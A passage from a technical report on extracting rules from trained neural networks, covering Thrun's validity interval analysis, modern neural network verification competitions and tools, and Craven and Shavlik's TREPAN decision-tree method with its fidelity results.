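| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.500 to 0.982 | 0.018 to 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.101 to 0.503 |
| 2 | 0.101 to 0.503 | 0.600 to 0.882 | 0.118 to 0.400 | 0.718 | 0.212 to 0.319 |
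| 3 | 0.212 to 0.319 | 0.700 to 0.782 | 0.218 to 0.300 | 0.918 | Nowhere |

In the third round, the smallest possible sum is 0.918, which contradicts the assumption that it is at most 0.9. No exception exists, so the rule is true for every x between 0 and 1.

The proof is quick because the true sum of 1 is well above the threshold. Each round cuts the difference between the two, 0.1, from each end of h1's range. If the threshold were 0.99, each round would cut only 0.01, and the method would need 24 rounds of narrowing to reach a contradiction.

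### The linear programs

In a larger network, the method works on one layer of weights at a time. Let a₁ to aₙ be the activations of the units in the earlier layer, and let i be a unit in the later layer. The validity intervals give these conditions:

lₖ ≤ aₖ ≤ uₖ, for every unit k in the earlier layer

Lᵢ ≤ wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + … + wᵢₙaₙ − thresholdᵢ ≤ Uᵢ, for every unit i in the later layer

Here lₖ and uₖ are the ends of unit k's validity interval, and Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the net inputs that would put unit i at the ends of its interval. For a logistic unit, activation a requires a net input of ln(a/(1 − a)), so an upper limit of 0.4 on the activation becomes an upper limit of −0.41 on the net input. The same conversion works for any strictly increasing transfer function. A unit with an interval from 0 to 1 has no limit on its net input.

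Converting activations to net inputs removes the curved transfer function, so every condition is linear. Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear conditions, can then narrow the intervals:

1. **Forward phase.** For each unit in the later layer, find the smallest and largest net input that the conditions allow. Convert these to activations and narrow the unit's interval if they are tighter.
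2. **Backward phase.** For each unit in the earlier layer, find the smallest and largest activation that the conditions allow, and narrow its interval in the same way.
3. **Repetition.** Apply both phases to every layer of weights, and continue until a contradiction appears or the intervals stop shrinking.

The method removes only values that can't occur under the conditions, so a contradiction proves the rule. If the intervals stop shrinking without a contradiction, the rule may be true or false.

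Linear programming also allows conditions on several inputs together. Craven notes that Thrun used this to test M-of-N rules, and that it can also test rules about which of several outputs is largest. An example is the rule for the five-input unit, "x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not-x5}". With true coded as 1 and false as 0, its second condition is x2 + x3 + (1 − x5) ≥ 2, or x2 + x3 − x5 ≥ 1. The unit's weighted sum is 6 + 4(x2 + x3 − x5), which must be at least 10, so it always exceeds the threshold of 9. Separate ranges for each input could not prove this, because x2, x3 and x5 can each be 0 or 1, and the worst combination gives a sum of only 2.

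### Finding rules to test

So far the method only tests a rule that someone has proposed. Thrun described two ways of generating rules automatically.

One way is to grow a box around an example. The box starts at zero width, containing only the example, and the network's output for that example sets the class. The method slightly widens the range of one input and tests the larger box. If it can prove that the whole box still belongs to the class, it keeps the change and tries to widen it further. In Craven's illustration, a rule that starts with x1 equal to 0.5 might first grow to cover x1 between 0.3 and 0.5.

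The other way starts with the most general rules, "every input belongs to C" and "no input belongs to C". When the method can't prove a rule, it splits the box into smaller boxes that don't overlap and tests each one. It continues until proven rules cover all the inputs. With true-or-false inputs, this becomes a search from short rules to longer ones, much like those in KT and Subset, except that it tests each rule on the whole network.

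Thrun also suggested training a decision tree on the network's training data to get readable candidate rules, then using the network's weights to test which of those rules hold for the network.

### True rules that it misses

A correct rule can fail the test because each linear program covers only one layer of weights. Suppose the small network above has two copies of h1 and two copies of h2, and an input belongs to C when the four activations add up to more than 1.8. The sum is always 2, so every input still belongs to C.

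This time, assuming the opposite does not narrow any interval, so the method finds no proof. If the sum is at most 1.8 and the other three units are as low as possible, one copy of h1 could be as high as 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.018 − 0.018 = 1.264, which is above its existing limit of 0.982. A copy of h2 could be as high as 0.782, which is above its limit of 0.5. The two copies of h1 always have the same activation, but only their separate ranges pass from one layer to the next, so the linear program for the output can set one copy high and the other low.

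Splitting the box solves the problem here. If the method halves the range of x whenever a test fails, it proves the rule in four pieces after seven tests:

- x from 0 to 0.125
- x from 0.125 to 0.25
- x from 0.25 to 0.5
- x from 0.5 to 1

The hidden units vary less within a smaller box, so their ranges allow fewer impossible combinations. But splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, because halving the range of each of 20 inputs once produces more than a million boxes.

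### The robot arm

Thrun's main experiment used a network that models a Mitsubishi robot arm with five joints. The network uses the joint angles to predict the position of the arm's tip and its angle to the table the arm stands on. Some joint settings are unsafe because they would drive the tip into the table. Thrun wanted rules that describe the safe and unsafe settings.

The network had five hidden units and learned from 8,192 examples. (The paper lists four inputs, which is probably a misprint, since there are five joint angles.) Thrun picked joint settings at random and grew a new rule from each one that no existing rule covered. Coverage is measured by volume and includes both safe and unsafe rules:

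| Rules extracted | Average share covered by each rule | Share covered by all the rules together |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

According to the paper's text, 11 rules are enough on average to cover more than half the space, but in the table even 100 rules cover less than half.

Some rules were very general. Starting from joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°, the method removed eight of the ten limits on the angles, leaving the rule that the arm is safe if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°. This rule alone covers 17.1% of the space and is easy to read.

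The full set is much less readable. The boxes overlap heavily, because a rule that starts outside the others can still grow into them. The first ten boxes would cover 97.9% of the space if they didn't overlap, but they cover only 30.2%. By the ten-thousandth rule, each covered setting falls under about 40 rules on average.

Most of the uncovered settings lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where an operator would most want an answer. The boundary is curved, so no finite number of boxes can cover every setting. An operator could cautiously treat every uncovered setting as unsafe, but that would rule out some useful movements.

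A proven rule also repeats any mistake the network makes about the arm. Thrun reported that the network was fairly accurate but didn't state its maximum error, so the rules don't guarantee the arm's safety.

### Thrun's own assessment

Thrun listed speed as a limitation. Even the small robot-arm network needs nearly 40 linear programs for each round of narrowing, and growing one box can take many tests. Thrun expected Craven and Shavlik's sampling method to speed up the search for candidate rules.

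Another limitation was that every condition in a rule had to be linear. Thrun considered replacing linear programming with an optimisation method that handles several layers at once. Such a method could find more general rules, but an efficient one might also accept rules that don't describe the network accurately.

Thrun doubted that every network has a short and accurate set of rules, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". The robot arm results support this doubt, at least for rules made of boxes, since the last 9,000 rules added only 23 percentage points of coverage. Thrun still thought the method promising for deep networks, because approximate methods can accumulate errors across layers. Validity interval analysis avoids false rules, but its ranges can become looser with each layer, so it may prove very little about a deep network.

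### Proving properties of networks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call this kind of proof neural network verification, and they compare their programs in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues ran 13 programs on standard hardware (2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem describes what a counterexample would look like. A program solves it by finding one or by proving that none exists, which is the same form of argument as Thrun's.

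Today's methods resemble Thrun's, but researchers may well have arrived at the idea again independently. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) dates the first use of interval arithmetic for this purpose to papers from 2018, 25 years after Gallant's test.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) later showed a limit of plain forward intervals in networks of ReLU units, which output the net input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It proves that, for a simple data set of three points on a line, intervals alone cannot prove all the required robustness properties of any feedforward ReLU network.

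The best programs in 2026 used linear bound propagation. For each unit, they calculate a lower and an upper bound that depend on the inputs, instead of two fixed numbers. In the small network from earlier, for x between 0 and 1:

h1 ≥ 0.5 + 0.482x

h2 ≥ 0.358 − 0.482x

When the two bounds are added, x cancels out, and the sum is at least 0.858, compared with 0.518 from plain intervals. The new bound is still below the threshold of 0.9, but if the program splits the range of x at 0.5 and recalculates the bounds, the sum is at least 0.95 in each half. The same split works for the network with duplicate hidden units because all the bounds double. Thrun's method needed four pieces for that network.

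This splitting is a form of branch and bound, which Subset also used. The leading programs combine it with linear bounds. Other programs use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as sets of linear expressions with shared variables. The shared variables record how units depend on one another.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, a close modern counterpart of Thrun's backward phase. Efficient verifiers at the time calculated bounds from conditions on the inputs alone. INVPROP also uses conditions on the outputs to tighten the bounds in earlier layers, and repeats this several times. It runs on graphics processors and doesn't need a linear programming solver. In one test on a control system, repeated tightening made the bounds on hidden units about 100 times narrower.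 The researchers added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 competition.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, including these:

| Network | Parameters | Problems solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
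| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Network size alone doesn't determine difficulty, since the program solved every problem on the largest network but only about three-fifths of those on the small transformers. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU units. The size of the region also matters, and some of the VGG16 problems allowed changes to only one pixel. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the test's designers had removed cases with known counterexamples, which makes false proofs hard to detect, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other tests.

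Most of these proofs would make poor rules for a reader. VGG16 has 150,528 inputs, and a proof about small changes to one photograph reveals little about how the network classifies other photographs. The ACAS Xu properties are closer to what Thrun wanted, because the networks have only five inputs and each property links conditions on those inputs to the network's advice.

Verifiers can't yet handle a complete language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) had to analyse each layer of the 2019 model GPT-2 separately. They built the set of possible activations at each layer from sample inputs instead of calculating it from the model's input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested bounds on the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the second layer, for very small changes, CROWN, a standard linear-bound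 method, certified 0.2% of the 480 properties tested, while a method based on zonotopes certified 47.9%. This version of GPT-2 has slightly fewer parameters than VGG16, so the difficulty again depends on more than size.

Covering all the inputs that belong to a class, as Thrun tried to do for the robot arm, remains harder than proving a single property. Researchers call this set of inputs the preimage of the class. *PREMAP* (2024) describes a way to approximate the preimage from inside and outside. Like Thrun's collection of boxes, the inner approximation contains only inputs that provably belong to the class.

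Marzari, Bicego and colleagues note in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) that calculating exact preimages is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Their method therefore doesn't aim for certainty, but guarantees with high probability that few inputs in a region are exceptions. It uses randomised decision trees to propose the regions and checks them with further samples.

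## How does TREPAN build a decision tree by questioning a network?

TREPAN generates inputs, runs the network on them and learns a decision tree from the network's outputs. The approach comes from Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method, which learns rules from a network's outputs instead of searching through all possible rules.

Most learning programs can use only the examples they are given. Finding out whether a new stretch of DNA is really a promoter takes laboratory work, but a single run of the network shows whether the network would classify it as one. The learner can therefore use the network as an oracle, a source of answers it can consult as often as needed.

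### The 1994 algorithm

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied six kinds of question that a learner might ask an oracle. In a membership query, the learner presents one complete case and asks whether it belongs to the class. In a subset query, the learner describes a region of cases and asks whether all of them belong, which is the same as asking whether a rule is valid. The 1994 algorithm used subset queries.

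It starts from a single case and writes the most specific rule that covers it, with one antecedent for each input. It then tries dropping each antecedent in turn, and a subset query settles whether the shorter rule still holds. On the five-input unit (weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, threshold 9), the starting case could have x1, x2 and x3 true and x4 and x5 false:

| Antecedent dropped | Rule tested | Lowest possible sum | Result |
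|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3, not-x4, not-x5 | 8 | Put x1 back |
| x2 | x1, x3, not-x4, not-x5 | 10 | Leave x2 out |
| x3 | x1, not-x4, not-x5 | 6 | Put x3 back |
| not-x4 | x1, x3, not-x5 | 10 | Leave not-x4 out |
| not-x5 | x1, x3 | 6 | Put not-x5 back |

Five queries produce "x1 and x3 and not-x5", one of the unit's three maximally general rules. The other two come from cases that no rule covers yet. Each rule takes one query per input, so a unit with 50 inputs needs 50 queries per rule, while an exhaustive search may need more than a quadrillion tests. This explains how the method could take about a tenth as many operations as exhaustive search in the promoter test.

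Rules that take little computation to extract can still be too numerous, as they would be for the earlier unit with 50 equal weights. Craven and Shavlik also described a version that extracts M-of-N rules. They later wrote in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* that methods limited to conjunctive rules typically produce rule sets far too complex to understand.

Craven gave further reasons for replacing the algorithm. A subset query about a single unit can be answered with one worst-case sum, but a query about a network with hidden units needs a method like validity interval analysis, which may confirm only overly specific rules. As the list of rules grows, it also becomes harder to find cases that no rule covers, as in Thrun's robot-arm experiment.

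### From rules to a tree

Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN at a conference in Denver in November 1995, and the paper appeared in print in 1996. The name stands for "trees parroting networks", although Craven admitted choosing it for its metaphorical sense (to trepan is to bore a hole in the skull). TREPAN uses only membership queries and produces a decision tree. Even a tree with only a root assigns a class to every possible case, so TREPAN doesn't have to search for unclassified cases. It only has to find where the tree and the network disagree.

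As Craven's thesis describes it, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the network on every training example, and replace the example's original label with the network's answer.
2. Create the root. If it has fewer than a set minimum of examples, draw extra cases and run the network on them too.
3. Take the most promising node from a queue and find the test that best separates the classes among its cases.
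4. Create a child node for each outcome of the test. Give each child the training examples that reach it, and top them up to the minimum with new cases that satisfy every condition on the path to that child.
5. Label each child with the most common class among its cases. If it seems to contain only one class, leave it as a leaf. Otherwise, add it to the queue.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit.

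Because of the first step, an example that the network misclassifies enters the procedure with the network's wrong answer. TREPAN never uses the correct answers, so its tree can improve on the network only where it fails to copy the network's answers. The M-of-N algorithm, by contrast, retrains its thresholds on the original labels, and its rules avoided most of the networks' mistakes.

### Why extra questions help deep in a tree

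An ordinary tree learner divides a fixed set of examples at every test, so it has less evidence for each decision as the tree gets deeper. One data set in the 1996 paper describes 303 heart patients. If every test divided them evenly, a node below four tests would have about 19 patients. A proportion estimated from 19 cases can have a standard error of 11 percentage points. With dozens of possible tests to compare, some will seem to separate 19 patients well by chance.

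In the 1996 experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test. At a node with 19 patients, it would generate another 981, which brings the standard error below 2 percentage points. The generated cases provide information about the network, which is what the tree has to describe, but no new information about heart disease, because the network's answers may be wrong.

At such a node, 98% of the evidence comes from made-up patients. How TREPAN generates them therefore matters most at the nodes with the fewest real patients to check them against.

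### Choosing where to ask

TREPAN concentrates on the kinds of case that actually occur, because a small tree usually can't match a complicated network everywhere. The tree may therefore be inaccurate about the network's behaviour on unusual inputs, which someone checking the network's safety might most want to examine. The simplest alternative would be to draw cases uniformly, with every combination of values equally likely. Craven considered this reasonable for someone who wants the tree to match the network equally well everywhere.

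TREPAN can use real but unlabelled cases, since the network can supply the labels. Biologists, for example, have large amounts of uncharacterised DNA sequence. Saved sensor readings from a robot or cases from a simulator would also work.

Otherwise, TREPAN builds a model of the training data, one feature at a time. For a discrete feature, such as a nucleotide, it records how often each value occurs. For a numerical feature, it uses kernel density estimation, which places a narrow bell curve over each observed value and averages the curves. The width of each curve is 1/√m, where m is the number of examples, so 100 examples give a width of 0.1 and 400 give 0.05. Because the width is the same for every feature, it makes sense only when the features are on a similar scale, such as 0 to 1. A program can draw a new value from this model by picking an observed value at random and adding a small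 random amount with the same spread as the bell curve.

Modelling each feature separately ignores connections between features. In the Function 2 data used to test NeuroRule, people receive no commission exactly when their salary is 75,000 or more. A model with separate distributions for salary and commission would generate high earners with commission and low earners without it. No such people appear in the network's training data, so its outputs for them could be arbitrary, but the tree would still have to fit those outputs.

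TREPAN partly corrects this by modelling the data again further down the tree. Suppose the root tests whether salary is at least 75,000. None of the training examples on the "yes" branch includes a commission, so a model built only from those examples will never generate one that does.

A local model also rests on fewer examples, which can make it worse than the general one, so TREPAN adopts it only if the distribution of at least one feature at the node differs significantly from the model used higher up the tree. It checks this with a chi-squared test for discrete features and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous ones, leaving out features that the path to the node already restricts. The threshold for significance is stricter when there are more features to compare. A node with few examples seldom shows a significant difference, so it normally keeps its ancestor's model. At a node with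 19 patients, TREPAN would therefore detect only strong connections between features.

### Drawing a case that fits the path

Every new case that TREPAN generates for a node has to satisfy the tests on the path from the root to that node. This is simple if each test concerns one feature, because TREPAN can remove the values that the path rules out and draw from what remains of each feature's distribution.

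M-of-N tests are harder because a case can satisfy them in several ways. TREPAN picks one of the test's conditions at random, favouring those more likely to hold, and imposes it on the case. It repeats this until M conditions hold. To draw a case that fails the test, it makes N − M + 1 of the conditions false.

Craven's example has a numerical feature x1, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a true-or-false feature x2, which is true half the time. The path to the node requires x1 to be above 0.4 and then requires at least 1 of {x1 below 0.6, x2 true}. TREPAN draws a case in these steps:

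1. Apply the first test, which leaves x1 spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.
2. Calculate how likely each condition in the second test is. The part of x1's range below 0.6 is 0.2 out of 0.6, so the first condition has a probability of 1/3. The second has a probability of 1/2.
3. Divide each probability by their sum, 5/6. TREPAN picks "x1 below 0.6" with probability 2/5 and "x2 true" with probability 3/5.
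4. Impose the chosen condition and draw the remaining values. In the example, TREPAN picks "x2 true" and then draws 0.65 for x1.

Craven's thesis says that this procedure draws from the joint distribution of the features, given that the path's conditions hold. In this example, that isn't quite right:

| Conditions that hold | Share of TREPAN's cases | Share in the correct distribution |
|---|---|---|
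| Both | 40% | 25% |
| Only x1 below 0.6 | 20% | 25% |
| Only x2 true | 40% | 50% |

Cases that satisfy both conditions come up too often because TREPAN can arrive at them by picking either condition first. Drawing x1 and x2 freely and discarding the cases that fail the test would give the correct proportions, but could waste many draws if the test rarely holds. The error affects only nodes below an M-of-N test that can be satisfied or failed in more than one way.

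Drawing cases is also the main reason for a restriction on the tree. A feature can't appear in more than one M-of-N test on the same path. Without this rule, a path might require all of the following:

- at least 1 of {x1, x2}
- at least 1 of {not-x1, x3}
- at least 1 of {not-x1, not-x3}

If TREPAN made x1 true to satisfy the first test, the second test would require x3 to be true and the third would require it to be false. TREPAN would have to go back and make x1 false and x2 true. Finding a case that satisfies many such tests is the general satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. When each feature appears in only one M-of-N test on a path, the values chosen for one test can't prevent another from being satisfied.

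Tests on a single feature don't cause this difficulty because they only narrow that feature's range, as "x1 above 0.4" did in Craven's example. The restriction also makes the tree easier to read, since readers don't have to work out how two M-of-N tests on the same feature interact.

### Building an M-of-N test

To choose a test, TREPAN first compares simple ones. For a numerical feature, it tries cut-offs halfway between neighbouring observed values, but only where the two values belong to cases of different classes. It measures how mixed the classes are by their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of cases in each class. Entropy is 0 if all the cases belong to one class and 1 if they are split evenly between two. A test's information gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy of its branches, weighted by the number of cases in each.

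In the 1996 paper, TREPAN scores tests by gain ratio, which is the information gain divided by the entropy of the branch sizes. It then builds an M-of-N test from the best simple test, using a method that Murphy and Pazzani devised for their tree learner ID2-of-3. At each step, TREPAN adds a condition and either keeps M the same or raises it by one. It makes the change that improves the gain ratio most, and stops when no change improves it.

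The five-input unit shows how this works. If TREPAN sees all 32 possible inputs equally often, the search goes like this:

| Test | Inputs that turn the unit on, if the test is true | Inputs that turn the unit on, if the test is false | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.31 |
| 2 of {x1, x2} | 6 of 8 | 2 of 24 | 0.37 |
| 3 of {x1, x2, x3} | 4 of 4 | 4 of 28 | 0.54 |
| 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not-x5} | 8 of 10 | 0 of 22 | 0.65 |

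No further change helps, so the last test becomes the root. It misclassifies only the two inputs in which x1 is false and the other three conditions hold. A second test, on x1 alone, separates those two from the other eight. The finished tree has two tests and describes the unit exactly, and TREPAN builds it without using any of the unit's weights.

The version in Craven's thesis uses plain information gain. C4.5 uses the gain ratio because plain gain favours tests with many outcomes, but TREPAN's tests all have two. On the five-input unit, this change alone would stop the search at its first step, because the gain falls from 0.311 for x1 to 0.298 for 2 of {x1, x2}. But the thesis version keeps the two best tests found so far, so 2 of {x1, x2} stays in second place and the search can continue through 2 of {x1, x2, x3} to the same four-condition test, which has a gain of 0.586.

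With thousands of cases and many possible conditions, a search can always find another condition that improves the gain slightly. The thesis version therefore accepts a change only if it divides the cases in a significantly different way, according to a chi-squared test. After the search, it goes through the conditions once and removes any that are unnecessary.

### Which node to expand first

Ordinary tree learners usually finish one branch before they start another. The order hardly matters to them, because they have a fixed set of examples and decide when to stop by looking at one node at a time. TREPAN also has a limit on the size of the whole tree, so working branch by branch could use up the entire allowance on one small group of cases. It instead expands the node with the highest score:

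score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those cases for which the node's current label matches the network's answer. For example, a node with a reach of 0.4 and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04. A node with a reach of only 0.1 but a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, so TREPAN expands that node first.

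The score is the share of all cases that reach the node and that the tree currently classifies differently from the network. Expanding the second node can therefore raise the tree's overall fidelity by at most 5 percentage points, compared with 4 for the first. The actual improvement depends on whether a good test exists, and TREPAN searches for one only after choosing the node. If the network's classifications at the second node follow no simple pattern, expanding the first might have helped more. Choosing the highest score is a sensible guess, but it doesn't guarantee the most faithful tree of a given size.

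Craven and Shavlik pointed out in their article on data mining that this order also lets the user stop at any time. The tree starts as a single node, and TREPAN always expands it where the most disagreement with the network remains. An early version is therefore a rough description of the whole network, whereas an unfinished list of proven rules covers only the cases it has reached.

### When to stop

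TREPAN leaves a node as a leaf if it is confident that nearly all the cases there belong to one class. The user chooses a tolerated share of exceptions, ε, and an acceptable risk of being wrong. In the thesis version, if every case so far belongs to the same class, the number of cases needed is

z²(1 − ε)/ε

where z depends on the risk. The 1996 experiments set both values at 5%. That makes z about 1.645, and the formula gives 52 cases. (It is an approximation. A node with exactly 5% exceptions would still produce 52 matching cases in a row about 7% of the time, and it takes 59 to bring that below 5%.) If TREPAN has too few cases, it draws more until it has enough or finds an exception.

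When the thesis version applies this test, it has at least 1,000 cases at every node, far more than 52. A single exception among 1,000 cases puts the node in the queue, but the node's score will be so small that the tree will normally reach its size limit before TREPAN expands it.

The 1996 experiments limited each tree to 15 tests, which allows 16 leaves. With 1,000 cases for each of the 31 nodes, building a tree takes at most 31,000 runs of the network when the training set is small. The simpler method of running the network on every possible input and fitting an ordinary decision tree to the results is impractical for the promoter problem, which has 57 positions with four possible nucleotides each, or about 2 × 10³⁴ inputs.

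The user can also set aside some cases as a validation set. Each expansion produces a larger tree, and TREPAN returns the one whose predictions most often match the network's on those cases.

C4.5 instead grows a tree that is too large and then cuts it back. This can help because a test that seems useless alone may make a test below it useful. Craven reported that TREPAN didn't seem to suffer from stopping early, and suggested that M-of-N tests make the problem less likely. The symmetry detector from the start of the report supports this. A test on any one of its six inputs has an information gain of zero, but 2 of {x1, x6}, which checks whether both end inputs are on, has a small positive gain.

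After building the tree, TREPAN checks for tests where every leaf below has the same class. It replaces each such test and everything below it with a single leaf, which makes the tree smaller without changing its answers.

### Models other than neural networks

TREPAN only needs the model under study to classify cases, so the model doesn't have to be a neural network. The 1996 paper suggested nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new case the class of the most similar stored examples. These are hard to interpret for a different reason, because the model is a long list of examples. Craven applied TREPAN to ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks into one answer. A decompositional method would have to extract rules from each network and then from the combination, but TREPAN needs only the final answer.

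TREPAN needs some data as well as the model. The 1996 paper defines the task as starting with a trained network and its training examples, and without those examples or a similar set, TREPAN cannot determine which cases are realistic. Someone with access to only the model could draw cases uniformly, but might get a tree that uses most of its 15 tests on combinations of features that never occur.

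## How closely did TREPAN's trees match their networks?

In the first tests of TREPAN, its trees gave the same answer as the network on 86% to 96% of new cases. They were also more accurate than trees that ordinary programs learned directly from the data. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* reports both results, from four problems:

- diagnosing heart disease (303 patients, 13 features)
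- recognising promoters (468 DNA sequences, 57 features)
- recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 sequences, 64 features)
- predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes (435 members, 15 features, after the removal of one vote to make the problem harder)

Craven and Shavlik used tenfold cross-validation, except for protein coding, where they used fourfold. The networks had at most one hidden layer, of up to 40 units. TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test, and a tree could have at most 15 tests. For comparison, C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learned trees from the training examples alone. Like TREPAN, ID2-of-3 uses M-of-N tests.

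| Problem | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% |

The networks were significantly more accurate than C4.5 and ID2-of-3 on all four problems. TREPAN's trees were significantly more accurate than both on every problem except promoters. Craven later explained that the problems were chosen because networks do better on them than ordinary trees, so the results don't show that TREPAN would beat C4.5 on other problems.

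The trees were also small:

| Problem | C4.5 tests | ID2-of-3 tests | ID2-of-3 conditions | TREPAN tests | TREPAN conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 | 15.7 | 48.8 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 11.2 | 12.6 | 47.5 | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 155.0 | 66.0 | 455.3 | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Voting | 20.1 | 19.2 | 77.3 | 11.2 | 20.8 |

Each C4.5 test has one condition. TREPAN's trees had slightly more conditions than C4.5's for heart disease and voting, twice as many for promoters, and far fewer for protein coding. TREPAN used fewer tests partly because only its trees had a fixed size limit.

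An ordinary tree will also agree with a network on most cases if both are usually right, so C4.5's fidelity would be a useful baseline. The 1996 paper doesn't report it, but the accuracies set an upper limit. On heart disease, C4.5 was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the network, so the two must have disagreed on at least 13.5% of cases. C4.5's fidelity was at most 86.5%, well below TREPAN's 94.1%. On the other three problems, the same calculation gives upper limits of 94% to 97%, above TREPAN's fidelity in each case. TREPAN's trees probably still matched the networks more closely than C4.5's did, because TREPAN learned from the networks' answers, but the published figures prove this only for heart disease.

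### Larger trees

Craven repeated the experiments with at least 10,000 cases per test and up to 31 tests per tree, and added two problems. One was predicting the stress of letters in English words, using the NETtalk data. The other was diagnosing faults in telephone lines, using an ensemble of 20 networks with nearly 11,000 weights and thresholds in total.

| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN conditions | C4.5 conditions |
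|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 96.0% | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 105.5 | 7.0 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 70.5 | 153.3 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 29.7 | 11.2 |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 26.3 | 35.0 |

TREPAN's trees were significantly less accurate than the networks on protein coding, NETtalk and telephone faults. They were significantly more accurate than both kinds of ordinary tree on heart disease, protein coding and telephone faults. On NETtalk, an improved version of ID2-of-3 did significantly better than TREPAN, which Craven attributed mainly to TREPAN's size limit. The ID2-of-3 trees there averaged 137 tests, compared with 26 for TREPAN's.

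On the promoter problem, fidelity was 3.4 percentage points higher than in the first experiment, but the number of conditions more than quadrupled and accuracy didn't improve. Craven suggested that the promoter networks relied substantially on many of the 57 positions, which a small tree can't reproduce.

The same trade-off appears in recent work. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) compared a language model's approximations of 32 models with an analyst's. The language model's approximations were more faithful for 28 of 32 models, but had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. They were least faithful for neural networks.

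### Did the trees copy the networks' mistakes?

Fidelity counts every disagreement between tree and network equally, but someone checking a network cares most about the cases it gets wrong. When there are only two classes, the published averages are enough to estimate how often TREPAN's trees repeated those mistakes.

In the first promoter experiment, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases, and exactly one of them was right each time. The network was 3.0 percentage points more accurate overall, so it must have been right and the tree wrong on about 8.65% of all cases, and the reverse on the other 5.65%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of all cases, so the tree made the same mistake on only 3.75%, or two-fifths of the network's errors.

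| Problem | Cases the network got wrong | Agreement when the network was right | Agreement when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 47 | 95% | 90% |
| Promoters | 44 | 90% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 1,180 | 95% | 58% |
| Voting | 34 | 97% | 83% |

A doctor could learn a good deal from the heart-disease tree about where the network goes wrong, but a biologist using the promoter tree for the same purpose would miss most of the network's errors, despite the tree's overall fidelity of 86%. In the second set of experiments, agreement on the network's promoter errors rose to about 59%. On protein coding, it stayed at 58% even though overall fidelity rose from 92.4% to 94.1%, so the improvement came from cases that the network classified correctly.

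### Exchange rates and elevators

Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had trained without planning to extract rules from them. Both networks output numbers, so each tree described a decision based on those numbers.

The first, by Weigend and colleagues, predicted changes in the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. The tree had to match the network's prediction of whether the rate would go up or down. It used five tests and 14 conditions, while C4.5's tree from the same data had 103. The network predicted the direction correctly on 61.6% of the 216 test days, the tree on 60.6% and C4.5's tree on 52.8%, although none of these differences was significant at the 5% level.

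The tree agreed with the network on only about 80% of days. It reached that level with its first test, and further tests barely helped. But when Craven simulated trading on the predictions, the tree's profits followed the network's closely. The explanation was that many of the network's predictions were close to zero, so the tree missed small fluctuations between "slightly up" and "slightly down" but captured the strong predictions. That is plausible, but gains and losses on the roughly 43 days of disagreement could also have cancelled out, and the comparison covers only one period.

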